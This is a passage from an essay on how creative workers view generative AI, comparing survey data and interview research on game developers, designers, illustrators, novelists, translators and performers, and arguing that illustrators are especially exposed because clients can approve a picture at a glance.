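The share who thought AI was harmful rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. GDC warns that the years are difficult to compare because it made more effort this time to reach marketers, investors and support staff. Business staff were more favourable to AI than artists, so including more of them probably didn't cause the rise.

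More than 1,600 people told GDC what guided their decisions about AI. GDC analysed the answers with its own AI tool and found that about 30 percent opposed any use of AI, mainly because of the source of the training data, energy consumption and the risk to jobs. Craft loss was not among the main reasons, but it comes up in the answers GDC printed. The Norwegian owner of a small studio had no use for tools that make assets "because creating the game is what gives us joy." A student in Illinois thought using AI would defeat the purpose of learning to make games.

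An audio director in New York said that no generated material in the studio reaches players. That rule protects composers and animators, but not concept artists, whose drawings are a step in production that players never see. A studio can replace those drawings without anyone outside noticing, whereas readers see book covers and might object if an illustrator were replaced.

### Designers and other people's work

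*Expertise, Identity, and the Blurring of Everyday Work* (Dowsett, 2026), a doctoral thesis, gives the closest account of how creative workers treat one another's skills. Dowsett interviewed 56 British designers from late 2023 and 44 of them again about a year later. They worked in graphic, motion, digital and service design, so most did work close to illustration and regularly bought illustrators' work.

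The designers kept for themselves the tasks they felt defined them, such as having the idea or drawing the logo. They were happy to let software do routine jobs in their own field, such as extending the background of a photograph. They used it most freely for work that people in other professions would normally do. One creative director gave ChatGPT the brief that used to go to a copywriter, a product designer saw no need to commission an illustrator when a basic prompt would do, and a third designer generated a voiceover for a client's video. "If I asked it to design a logo, I'd be offended," said a senior designer who felt fine about having AI write headlines.

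Dowsett calls this "creative trespassing". Some who did it felt bad, including one who knew a lot of copywriters and had used ChatGPT to write copy for a website. But none suggested that a copywriter might do the same to them by generating a logo.

In the first round of interviews, designers often dismissed generated work as childish or unoriginal for the tasks they wanted to keep for themselves. In the second round, a year later, they thought much better of the software but still did not want to use it for those tasks. An executive director said that a design made in five minutes would probably bring less pride than one that took an hour or two. A creative lead said that if the idea came from a tool, "I have less ability to take credit for it." Better software had removed much of the designers' objection about quality, but they still expected to take less pride in work made with it.

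The designers may have been protecting the work they charge most for. The interviews can't rule this out, because the same tasks bring them satisfaction, reputation and fees. Dowsett also interviewed only designers, not the copywriters and illustrators they stopped hiring.

### Comparing the trades

*Brave New World?* draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators in several trades, but its figures for musicians and illustrators are not directly comparable. The Stage explains that it compiles surveys that five organisations carried out between 2023 and 2025. The musicians' figure answers a broader question, about a threat to their living, while the illustrators' figure of nearly a third concerns commissions already lost or cancelled. A reader who ranked the trades by these numbers would wrongly conclude that musicians had suffered more than twice as much as illustrators.

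The other surveys have the same problem:

| Trade | What software can supply | What respondents said | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelists | A manuscript | 51% think AI is likely to replace their work entirely | University of Cambridge |
| Translators | A translated text | 86% have less job security | Katell and colleagues |
| Musicians | A song or a recorded part | Nearly three-quarters see a threat to their living | The Independent |
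| Performers | A voice or a likeness | 19% have received a request for material to make a digital double | University of Glasgow |
| Game artists | One step in a production line | 64% think AI is bad for the industry | GDC |

Katell and colleagues gave every trade the same questionnaire. Across all 335 workers, 68 percent said AI had reduced their job security, 61 percent said other people valued their work less, 55 percent reported lower pay, and nearly as many, 49 percent, found their work less meaningful. Among performing artists, 82 percent said their job security had fallen, a slightly smaller share than among translators. Nobody in visual arts and design said AI had made their work more secure, whereas 13 percent in music and audio production did. Unions helped to recruit the sample, and with 335 people spread over at least seven trades, some of these groups must be very small.

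### Files that arrive without their makers

Complaints might be strongest where the finished product is a file, because the client doesn't need its maker to be present. An illustrator can email a picture and may never meet the client, while a stage actor has to turn up. A survey by the union Equity for *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022) provides a rough test, because voice actors mostly deliver recordings. ArtsProfessional reports that 93 percent of voice actors thought AI put their opportunities for work at risk, compared with 65 percent of all performers. The answers are several years old, but both figures come from the same survey, so differences in recruitment can't explain much of the gap.

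Freelancers fit the same pattern. Katell and colleagues found that 61 percent of self-employed workers had lost pay because of AI, against 30 percent of employees. Freelancers mostly sell finished work, while employees also attend meetings, know the firm and are there when something goes wrong. The 82 percent figure for performing artists is harder to fit, unless many of them were voice or screen actors whose work also reaches the client as a recording.

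All this evidence concerns work and pay. The fact that work is delivered as a file explains complaints about craft less well. A novelist sends the publisher the same kind of file whether AI wrote the chapters or only checked a date, yet 97 percent of the novelists surveyed were extremely negative about the first use and 30 percent about the second. Designers objected to using AI to generate a logo but not a headline, though both reach the client as files. People in these trades complain most about craft when software does the part of the job they regard as their own.

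Illustrators regard making the picture as their own part of the job, and the picture is also what the client wants. The same is true of novelists and their text, but an editor needs days to read a novel and judge whether it holds together, while a client can approve a picture at a glance. Almost every other creative trade also has to buy pictures, such as covers for novels, artwork for albums, posters for plays and characters for games. Katell and colleagues mention writers who can now make their own book covers or audiobooks as an example of AI helping freelancers become more self-sufficient. Each time a writer does so, an illustrator or voice artist may lose a job, even if that writer would never let software draft a chapter.
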